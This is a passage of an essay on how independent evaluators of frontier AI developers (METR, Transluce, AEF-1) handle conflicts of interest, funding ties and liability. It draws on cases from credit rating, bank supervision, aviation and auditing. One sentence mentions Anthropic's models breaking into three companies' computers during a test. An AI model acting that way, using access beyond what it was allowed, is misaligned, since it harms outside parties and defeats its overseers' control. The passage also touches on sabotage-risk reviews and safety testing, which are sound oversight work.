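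That exception reconciles the two studies. Suppose an analyst covers 20 companies and expects one of them to hire her eventually, but doesn't know which. If she does one company a favour, there is only a 5% chance that it is her future employer, while all 20 can see whether she is good at her job. Once a company starts talking to her about a position, a favour to that company is almost certain to benefit her future employer. The danger is greatest when the analyst has a particular employer in mind, which is also when an institution can most easily act, provided she tells somebody.

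DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) similarly found that SEC lawyers who later left for private law firms had, on the whole, pursued their cases more aggressively than those who stayed. A complete ban on evaluators moving to AI companies could therefore remove a useful incentive, and would probably also deter good people from becoming evaluators. Taking evaluators off a case when they start job talks would have much smaller drawbacks.

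### Inspectors and their garages

In many American states, drivers take their cars to private garages for emissions tests. The garages have a reason to be lenient because drivers want to pass. In a 2002 study of California, Hubbard found that drivers were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them.

Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, asked whether leniency in car inspections depends on the inspector or the garage. Some inspectors worked at more than one garage, so the researchers could compare the same person's results under different employers. They adjusted for the type and condition of the cars, because a garage that tests newer cars should pass more of them. When inspectors moved between garages, their pass rates shifted towards each garage's usual rate.

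The researchers couldn't see inspectors cheat, and some differences between garages may have innocent causes, such as the equipment. Still, the result makes it harder to judge a verdict by the signer's character, because an inspector with a strict record at one garage may be lenient at the next. It also suggests that institutions can help, since a strict garage apparently makes its inspectors stricter. But the garages were deciding how far to satisfy customers more than they were protecting inspectors from customers' wishes.

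The Chinese auditors who failed with one client after another seem to have been at fault as individuals. But they mostly stayed at one firm while their clients changed, so people can differ within an institution and still adapt when they move to another.

An embedded evaluator works for METR but sits among Anthropic's staff, and could adopt either organisation's standards. Bank supervisors have long worked in the same way, inside the banks they oversee.

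### Resident examiners at the New York Fed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he cited the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest American banks, has had serious problems with this arrangement.

After the 2008 crisis, William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people and reported in 2009. He found that staff had often noticed problems but were afraid to speak up. Managers wanted consensus, and repeated internal review weakened findings. Examiners also deferred to the banks they supervised, partly because they relied on them for information.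 One person told him that regulatory capture had set in within three weeks.

Beim attributes much of the pressure to colleagues and managers at the New York Fed. A developer's safety team can also influence an embedded evaluator by answering questions quickly or slowly. But the evaluator's own managers decide whether to respond to slow answers by softening the report or by including the delay in it.

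The New York Fed responded by hiring more outside specialists, whom it expected to speak up. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in October 2011 to examine legal and compliance matters at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said the New York Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

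Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts of them public in 2014. In the recordings, supervisors plan to confront Goldman over a deal and then raise it rather gently. The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance, and Goldman said it did have a policy. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without a trial, so no court decided why she lost her job.

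Even if the New York Fed's account is accurate, its earlier reforms had not made it easy for a junior examiner to press a disagreement. Segarra's case only partly supports the view, sometimes drawn from it, that brave individuals are preferable to timid institutions. She could see Goldman's records because she worked for the regulator, and the regulator could end that access by dismissing her. A company could likewise end the access of a named reviewer it had invited.

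Supervisors often rotate examiners so that nobody stays long enough to become too friendly with a bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied a related arrangement in which state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. Both use the same rating scale, and a bank can't choose which of them examines it next. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did.

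Friendships and hopes of a job may not explain why state supervisors were lenient. An earlier version of the paper found no support for the revolving door as the cause, and suggested that the supervisors gave more weight to the local economy. The study also looked at rotation between agencies, so it can't show what happens when one agency rotates its own staff. It does suggest that changing the examiner may achieve little if the replacement works for the same managers. Two AI institutes that took turns examining one developer would at least reveal such differences in leniency.

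### The list of audits

People who leave an organization to join a company it judges can take confidential information with them. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspects a selection of each large firm's audits and keeps the selection secret until shortly before the inspectors arrive. KPMG had done badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspector, who brought confidential lists with him.

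According to the SEC, senior partners at KPMG asked Sweet in his first days which audits the PCAOB would inspect, and one told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Another inspector, Cynthia Holder, joined the firm a few months later. She obtained more information from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG. Partners then had the audits due for inspection checked again before the inspectors came, so that KPMG's work would look better than it was.

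The scheme ended in February 2017, when a KPMG partner who had learned that her audit was on the list reported it. KPMG told the authorities and dismissed several people, including the head of its American audit practice. In 2019 it admitted the facts in an SEC order and paid $50 million. The order also covered KPMG auditors who had shared answers to training exams, including exams on ethics.

The leak involved pressures at both KPMG and the PCAOB. Sweet was new at KPMG and under pressure from bosses who wanted something from him. Wada, at the PCAOB, was thinking of a future employer, much like the analysts who gave favours. But KPMG also had a partner who refused to benefit and a legal department that acted on her report. A large firm has more people who might object to wrongdoing, although it also gives people more chances to do wrong together.

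An AI evaluator has secrets of the same kind, such as unpublished test questions. Someone who moves from METR to a developer may help their new colleagues guess what METR will look for, even without doing anything improper. An institute could reduce the damage by changing its private tests whenever someone who knew them moves to a company it assesses, but that would be expensive if people move often.

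### Engineers who checked Boeing for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's engineers check on its behalf. For decades it appointed these engineers individually. Boeing paid the ones who worked there, but the FAA supervised them in this role, and they could report problems directly to the agency.

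A 2005 rule allowed the FAA to authorise a whole organisation instead of individual engineers. Boeing received this authorisation in 2009 and could then choose the engineers itself. They reported to managers in a special unit within the company. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the change in its 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX.

The committee obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of these engineers. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The results show that a unit set up to act for the regulator had not protected many of its members from pressure by their employer. Without a similar survey from before 2009, these figures aren't evidence that the new arrangement made matters worse.

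The 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down and later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that calling MCAS a new function might mean more work to certify the aircraft and train pilots. According to the committee, one of the authorised engineers agreed that Boeing could use the name MCAS internally while describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. The engineer had a formal duty to the FAA but worked for Boeing, as did the people who wanted the simpler description.

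In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each engineer and protected the engineers' direct contact with the agency. When the FAA interviewed 32 of about 1,400 authorised engineers at Boeing in 2021, roughly a third still reported problems. An expert panel concluded in 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising the unit, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

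Boeing's engineers were identifiable people with professional reputations both before and after 2009, and Boeing paid them throughout. The change was in who chose them and whom they answered to, which is the distinction that matters to people who hold the third position. But the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, so working for the FAA did not fully protect specialists from company pressure.

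The arrangement for METR's evaluators at Anthropic is closer to the older one, because their employer is outside the company. But unlike the FAA, which could refuse to certify an aircraft, METR has no power to refuse certification to a model.

### Friends in a small field

METR has openly said, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. He adds that the rule has to cover the evaluator's managers too, because they control the evaluator's career.

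Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended, which answers the charge that the investigator was married to a board member at the time. When talks about the seat began also matters, because the rating analysts did their favours before they changed jobs.

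People at AI companies and safety organisations told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of the companies are well suited to evaluate models. Both points are true. Former employees' suitability is a reason to involve them in assessments, but it does little to settle which parts they should do.

Some complaints are about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with money and careers. It has supplied much of the money and many of the people in AI safety. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too closely tied to the leading companies, and that critics have also singled out individuals at METR for their ties to the movement.

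Friendships and belief in a movement could easily pull a reviewer in opposite directions. A reviewer with a friend at Anthropic has a reason to be gentle with the company, but one who also believes in a movement that takes human extinction seriously has a reason to look hard for danger, and perhaps to see it where it isn't. The movement tie should make METR's conclusion that current risk is low more convincing to a reader who fears alarmism, while the friendships should make it less convincing to one who fears favouritism. The complaint about effective altruism is strongest when it concerns money, because some of the movement's donors also own parts of the companies.

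### Donors who own shares

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces these connections across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. His examples include the head of Guidelight, who previously worked at OpenAI, at a research centre funded by effective altruists and at a philanthropic adviser. They also include a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce, one of the evaluators that now assess OpenAI.

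Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid "Cleaner Futures" to inspect them. The comparison is effective but a little unfair. Oil companies have mostly funded groups that play down the harm their products do, whereas many of these donors say they give because they are afraid of AI. Bak-Coleman dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as the work of cranks, so he has less reason than most to give the donors credit for that fear. Still, a donor's good intentions are hard to verify, and he is right that people will judge how the funding and inspections are structured.

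According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It took no money from the companies themselves. It also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, held directly or through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems.

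These figures count only people who worked for a developer when they donated. The 32% would not include someone who left Anthropic in May and donated Anthropic shares in June, or an outside investor, though both might profit if Anthropic did well. Employees of two companies provided more than a third of Transluce's revenue, and the share from everyone with a stake in the industry could be considerably higher.

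METR is stricter and refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. But its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Gyges traces another funding link between Anthropic and METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but says he can't prove it.

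Money that reaches an evaluator through several intermediaries probably exerts less pressure than a direct fee. Nobody at RAND has an obvious reason to punish METR for a harsh report on Anthropic. The funding is more likely to affect who gets to be an evaluator at all. Open Philanthropy's summary of its conflict-of-interest policy says that the staff who investigate grants are often closely tied to other funders and grantees in their field. People find it easier to trust the competence of those they know. If nobody in that circle had met an institute's founders, the institute might struggle to raise its first million, however independent it was.

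Evaluators' own shares are simpler to deal with. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Former employees can't always comply at once, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. One evaluator who had worked at OpenAI could sell only during occasional windows set by the company, and couldn't give the shares away in the meantime. An institute can keep such a person from working on OpenAI evaluations until the shares are gone, but a lone reviewer would have to turn the work down.

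### What AEF-1 asks

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to its rules on independence, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which issued the standard on 4 December 2025. AEF-1, which comes with a checklist, requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and to disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation.

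The answer did not satisfy him. In his second post, of 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman went through the standard clause by clause.

| What AEF-1 covers | What he says it misses | His example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers | One evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job |
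| Control of the evaluator by the developer under evaluation | Control by one of the developer's competitors | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI |
| Shares held by a spouse or dependant | Other relatives, friends and colleagues | An invented evaluator who gives his shares to his sister |

The case in the first row is the most serious. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, but one of the people working on the assessment was discussing a job with the company at the time. Rating analysts did favours in almost exactly this situation. There is no evidence that the evaluator did one, and several people wrote the assessment.

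Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures. METR therefore disclosed a conflict that the checklist didn't ask about, as AEF-1's general duty to disclose would seem to require. That is to METR's credit, but the standard worked because METR went beyond the checklist. A less scrupulous evaluator could tick "No" without mentioning such a conflict.

His other examples of recent ties are weaker but still awkward. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and was credited in its report on four companies, including OpenAI, but the checklist did not show where he had worked. A researcher who had advised OpenAI on AI's power to persuade later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask authors about ties from the past few years, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.

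Evaluators sometimes have to use people with ties to the companies because the field is small, but that does not excuse this omission, since the *PNAS* rule only requires authors to list such ties. Adding a question about the past four years would take evaluators a few minutes and exclude nobody.

The Goodfire example shows why the direction of a conflict matters. Anthropic's investment might make Goodfire too hard on OpenAI, or it might have no effect. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds its stake. If it does, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose this, but Bak-Coleman objects that the standard would still allow the assessment to go ahead. American heart associations handle similar cases by letting a panel member with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

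### Disclosing a tie or acting on it

Under METR's policy on conflicts, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down every potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read the description would have materially less trust in the assessment. This is a better test than a checklist because it covers ties that nobody thought to list. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine the reasonable person, and someone who has spent years in the field may find it normal for an evaluator to share a house with a developer's employee. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result, which would let an outsider make the judgment.

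Disclosure alone may also do less than people hope. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even higher advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. The researchers suggest that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. Students estimating the value of coins are in a different position from METR's staff, but the experiment is a reason to keep people with a direct interest from deciding the verdict, as well as to disclose that interest.

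Institutions have a clear advantage in handling conflicts of interest, if they choose to use it. They can move a conflicted expert to another company's case, or have the expert supply technical facts while a colleague writes the conclusion. They could also follow the American rule on credit ratings by reopening a recent assessment when someone who worked on it joins the company it covered. A named reviewer working alone can disclose a tie or decline the job, but nobody is there to notice if they do neither.

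Supporters of named reviewers reply that fame offers the same protection. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that experts who have spent decades building a public reputation are materially harder to capture quietly, because their names are at stake. The company has an interest in this claim because it is describing its own experts. Kempf's results partly support the argument, because her analysts gained from being known as accurate. But they lost that advantage when a particular bank was about to hire them, and friendship may sway a famous person as easily as anyone else.

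Fame earned outside AI safety might help more. Curi reports that a former adviser to President Trump suggested John Carmack, a famous programmer, as a judge of AI systems. Companies such as the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluate AI for their clients and would have fewer friends on a developer's safety team, though a large contractor has its own commercial ties. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and to let them say where their conclusions differ. If all of these organisations are Forum members, they may share many donors and friends.

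## Who can be held liable

A reviewer who goes easy on a friend's company, or who doesn't look very hard, usually risks only embarrassment. If people harmed by a bad verdict could sue, the reviewer would risk money as well. Such liability is meant to make reviewers careful and to compensate the people harmed by their carelessness.

A lawsuit can ruin an individual reviewer financially and still not recover enough to cover a large harm. An auditing firm has more money and can buy more insurance, but the person who made the mistake may pay very little of the damages.

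### What a judge can afford to lose

Courts often treat a person as careless for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose an extra check of a safety claim costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one in a thousand. The check prevents $1 million in harm on average, so the reviewer should do it. But a reviewer who owns only $2 million can't lose more than that, which makes them what lawyers call "judgment-proof". Skipping the check costs this reviewer only $2,000 on average, so the threat of a lawsuit is far too weak to justify spending $200,000 on it.

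The threat of liability would justify this check only if the judge had at least $200 million to lose. A large accounting firm has that much, but METR recently raised only $71 million. If the accident would cost trillions, no judge could pay the damages in full. Liability is therefore a reason to prefer big commercial firms to individuals, but a much weaker reason to prefer the nonprofits that assess AI companies today.

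Firms also differ in how they share a loss. According to HKICPA, Hong Kong's professional body for accountants, when a court finds the auditors responsible, a traditional partnership pays first from its insurance, then from the firm's assets, and then from the personal assets of every partner, including those who had nothing to do with the audit. In a limited liability partnership, innocent partners keep their personal assets. Henderson, in his review of Macey, worried that partners would then have less reason to watch one another.

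*The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) studied audit firms in the United Kingdom that became limited liability partnerships. It found no evidence that the firms did worse audits, lost market share or charged lower fees afterwards, but they did shift towards riskier publicly traded clients.

Larger firms and those more exposed to lawsuits were more likely to make the switch, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even after switching, a careless partner could lose a career, and the firm could lose everything it owned. But the result counts against the idea that partners audit well only because they could lose their homes over a colleague's mistake. It suggests that liability affects which clients auditors accept more than how they audit. An AI assessor who faced unlimited liability might similarly turn away the developer that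 most needed assessing.

### Rating agencies after 2010

Credit rating agencies used to defend their ratings as opinions, which the American constitution protects as free speech. An investor who sued had to show that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the financial crisis. It let investors sue an agency for knowingly or recklessly failing to investigate a bond properly, and made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies.

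Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, studied 26,625 corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012 to see whether the Act made rating agencies more accurate. They counted a rating as a false warning if the agency called a bond speculative and the issuer did not default within a year.

| | Before the Act | After the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of a speculative rating, adjusted for the company's condition | 1 | 1.19 |
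| Odds of a false warning, adjusted in a similar way | 1 | 1.84 |
| Average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Average fall in the company's share price after a downgrade | 2.46% | 1.25% |

Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies lowered ratings to protect themselves, because an agency is unlikely to be sued over a low rating for a company that survives. Investors noticed and reacted less to downgrades, but their reaction to upgrades didn't change.

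The weaker reaction to downgrades is better evidence than the rise in false warnings that ratings had become less useful, though for share prices the difference is only marginally significant. Few bonds default within a year, so almost any speculative rating counts as a false warning. Before the Act, 44.8% of all ratings did. The unadjusted share fell to 39.2% afterwards because companies' finances were recovering. The figure of 1.84 therefore mainly shows that agencies gave low ratings more readily to companies in similar condition.

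The recovery could also explain some of these changes. But the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold in industries where Fitch had a small market share, and by only a third elsewhere. That fits the theory that Moody's and S&P became most defensive where their reputations were most valuable.

The study could not measure whether the Act reduced the number of defaults that ratings failed to warn of, which was the main benefit Congress wanted. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, before or after the Act.

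*Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, by Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, reaches the more favourable conclusion that ratings became more informative after the Act, except for highly complex assets. The two studies disagree about simpler bonds, but neither gives much reason to expect that lawsuits would improve assessments of something as complex as a frontier model.

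False warnings also do harm. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) reports that after the Act, companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less than similar companies without ratings.

A judge can also avoid liability by refusing to give an opinion. Another part of the Act made agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for new securities. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. The market for securities backed by bundles of loans froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those securities.

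### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had listed as cash probably did not exist. EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts for 2014 to 2018. According to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*, EY wrote to Wirecard twice in March 2017 to complain that it had not seen enough proof of some revenue, and threatened to restrict its approval. It then approved the accounts without conditions on 5 April.

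In 2023, Germany's audit regulator, APAS, punished both EY and individual auditors over audits of Wirecard. It fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, though EY could renew existing contracts (Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*). Five current and former EY auditors faced fines of €23,000 to €300,000 (Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*).

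The largest personal fine was more than half the size of the firm's, so the individuals were fined much more heavily relative to what they could afford. EY probably lost far more from the ban and from the departure of clients such as Commerzbank than from its fine, but unlike Andersen it survived.

The regulator couldn't punish seven other auditors because they had handed back their licences. Personal penalties are a weak threat to someone ready to leave the profession, and they would be even weaker against named reviewers of AI companies, who don't need a licence.

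*German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that APAS also avoided deciding whether EY had acted with intent or negligence. The distinction could affect how much EY owed, because German law at the time limited a negligent auditor's liability to a listed client to €4 million per audit but set no limit for deliberate wrongdoing.

The victims are unlikely to recover much from Wirecard itself. Deloitte Legal puts the money available at about €650 million, against claims of around €15.5 billion, or roughly four cents per euro claimed. In November 2025 American investors dropped their case against Wirecard and its former chief executive because there was no money to recover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wirecard Investors Drop Fraud Case as Recovery Money Fizzles Out* (2025). EY is still in business and solvent, so it is the obvious party to sue.

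Suing EY, Wirecard's auditor, has proved difficult. Thousands of German investors relied on a joint test case, which could deal only with false information given to the market. BayObLG's *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025), a ruling by Bavaria's highest court, excluded the claims against EY because an auditor does not itself communicate its opinion to the market. Wirecard's managers had published EY's opinion with the accounts. Knauth's *Bundesgerichtshof* (2026) reported in October that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had upheld the ruling.

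Investors can still sue EY separately for breaching its duties as an auditor, and their lawyers want to restart cases that courts had put on hold (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026)). Wirecard's insolvency administrator is seeking €1.5 billion from EY. In December 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ordered EY to give him access to its files, including internal working papers, but his claim to the files for 2014 and 2015 came too late. The verdict in the criminal trial of Wirecard's former executives is expected on 14 January 2027 (*WDH/Wirecard* (2026)).

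Victims could pursue EY as a firm, but more than six years after the collapse they are still arguing about how to do so. The reason EY escaped the test case might not apply to METR, because METR publishes its own reviews. An assessor that gives its verdict privately to a developer, and lets the developer publish it, is closer to EY's position.

### Who would sue an AI assessor

An AI assessor usually signs a contract with the developer that includes a promise to keep the developer's secrets. If the assessor leaks them, the developer can sue for breach of contract. If the hackers who probed METR in May had copied confidential material from several developers, METR might have faced claims from some of the world's richest companies.

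People harmed by a model have no contract with the assessor, so they would have to persuade a court that the assessor owed them a duty of care. American courts have long been cautious about recognizing such a duty when the harm is financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm over a merely negligent audit, because the number of people who might rely on an audit has no obvious limit. Courts are often more sympathetic to people with physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the magazine publisher that had given the shoes its seal of approval.

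The woman had relied on the seal when she bought the shoes, but someone hurt by a terrorist who got help from a chatbot has probably never heard of METR. The victim would also have to show that a better assessment would have prevented the attack. Assessors with less power are harder to hold responsible, because one that can't stop a release could reply that the company would have gone ahead anyway.

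A critical reviewer may also be sued for defamation. Defending even a weak claim could cost an individual more than a year's income, while an institute can spread the cost. So in practice, both individuals and institutes have more to fear from saying too much about a developer than from missing a danger to the public.

### Safe harbours and insurance

Researchers who test AI products without an invitation also risk being sued or having their accounts suspended. Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but safety testers have to make such attempts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to do either to researchers who test in good faith. The promise would matter most to individuals, who often can't pay a lawyer to find out whether a test is legal.

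A company can make that promise only for itself. If a test goes wrong and a model breaks into somebody else's computers, as Anthropic's models did to three companies, the owners can still sue. That seems right, because they never agreed to take part in the test. A safe harbour that blocked their claims would make testing cheaper by leaving strangers to pay for accidents.

Other proposals would protect developers. One version of SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified the model. Such a defence would give developers a strong reason to accept outside assessment, but also to look for a lenient assessor.

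Protecting certified developers from liability could also leave victims with almost nobody to sue. Suppose a certified model causes $500 million of damage, the certificate protects the developer, and the assessor has $20 million in assets and insurance. Even if the victims prove that the assessor was careless, they recover at most 4% of their losses. A legislature could reduce this shortfall by limiting the developer's protection to the amount of the assessor's insurance, or by withdrawing it when the developer hid something from the assessor.

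Without such protection, the assessor could instead have to pay for harm caused mostly by others. ICAEW, which represents chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives the example of an employee who commits a fraud. A court finds the employee 80% responsible, a software company 10% and the auditors 10%. The employee has no money and the software company has closed, so the auditors pay everything. ICAEW adds that the largest audit firms can't buy enough insurance to cover such risks. ICAEW has an interest in the matter because it represents the people who would have to pay, but an AI assessor could end up in the same position if an accident bankrupted a developer. Making each party pay only its own share would protect the assessor, but the victims in ICAEW's example would then recover only 10% of their losses.

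Insurance lets a small institute, or even an individual, pay for moderate harms. An insurer might require a second reviewer or refuse to cover people with poor records. But insurers have almost no past claims against AI assessors on which to base their prices, and they would rather see many needless warnings than pay for one missed danger. They could therefore push assessors towards defensive verdicts like those rating agencies gave after 2010.

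### What American law requires

In July 2026 Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, 2026) and begins in January 2028.

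On an ordinary reading, "independent third party" could mean a person or a firm. But a yearly audit of a large developer is too much work for a person without staff, so the rule will probably favour institutions even if it allows individuals. The developer also hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules.

The audit's scope limits what the auditor could be blamed for. The Act requires each developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses internally (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). An auditor who checks compliance could correctly report that a company had followed its framework, even if the framework was poor and later failed to prevent a disaster.

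Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company big enough to need an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit would cost at least about that much, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit. People harmed by a model can't sue under the Act and would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

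DLA Piper (2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are very similar to the Illinois law, except that they do not require an audit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting developers to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify the developers' claims. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An outside reviewer who finds a false safety claim could therefore give the state grounds to fine the developer, despite having no legal power.

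The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put more pressure on the judges by letting the government revoke the licences of verifiers that do poor work. For an organisation that depends on verification work, losing its licence could be a bigger threat than a lawsuit whose damages it couldn't pay, but it would matter little to a professor who reviews one model a year. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

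Another federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers for harm from defective products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. If developers had to pay for more of the damage, they would have more reason to want an assessment that found real problems. They might also become more reluctant to put bad news in writing, since a victim's lawyer could later use it in court.

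### Missed dangers and false alarms

The error that liability encourages depends on what each mistake would cost the judge. Let *M* be the judge's loss from approving a system that turns out to cause harm, *F* the loss from a warning that turns out to be needless, and *p* the chance of harm. Approving the system costs the judge *pM* on average, and warning costs (1 − *p*)*F*. A judge who cares only about these losses will warn when

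*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The amounts in the table are invented.

| Who can make the judge pay | Loss from a false alarm | Loss from a missed danger | The judge warns if the chance of harm is above | Likely error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly the developer, as with AI assessors now | $1 million | $100,000 | 91% | Missed danger |
| Mainly people who relied on the verdict, as with rating agencies after 2010 | $100,000 | $10 million | 1% | False alarm |
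| Both equally | $1 million | $1 million | 50% | Depends on the true stakes |

A threshold of 1% is about right if a needless delay costs society $50 million and a missed danger costs $5 billion. Dimitrov and colleagues' results are a weaker argument against liability for AI assessors than they first appear, because missing a catastrophe is so much worse than delaying a product. But if the threshold falls so low that assessors warn about every model, their warnings no longer help anyone tell which models are dangerous.

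Allowing larger claims isn't enough to make an individual or a small institute behave as in the table's second row, because *M* can't exceed what the judge owns or has insured. The Illinois Act hardly changes *M*. Its penalties give developers a reason to get an audit on record, which makes missed dangers more likely unless somebody checks the auditors. A safe harbour for certified developers would have the same effect, but more strongly.

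An overseer of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose could instead punish assessors for skipping checks they had agreed to do, whether or not any harm followed. The penalty could be small enough for an individual to pay, and it would apply equally to careless warnings and careless approvals. APAS penalized EY's auditors in roughly this way, for breaches of professional duty, but it announced the penalties almost three years after Wirecard collapsed. A regulator would have to inspect assessments routinely, including those that seemed to have gone well, to catch careless work before a disaster.

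## What the AI arrangements of 2025 and 2026 show

No regulator inspects the work of the people who assess AI companies, so their independence depends mostly on the terms they can get from those companies. Those terms changed considerably within a year. METR read documents and interviewed one employee for its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025. By October 2026, six METR staff had almost as much access to Anthropic as an employee.

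In all of these cases, METR published its verdicts as an organisation. METR took no fees from developers, though it used their models free of charge. It is funded mainly by donations, some of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, and earns a little from advising the European AI Office. The developer also chose the assessor every time, so the cases can help show how access and secrecy affect a verdict under that arrangement, but not what would happen if somebody else made the choice.

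### The answer that changed

Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its sabotage report on 20 August 2025. A few METR staff had already commented on earlier drafts as individuals. The METR team also read a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, looked at samples of test data, and questioned Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel.

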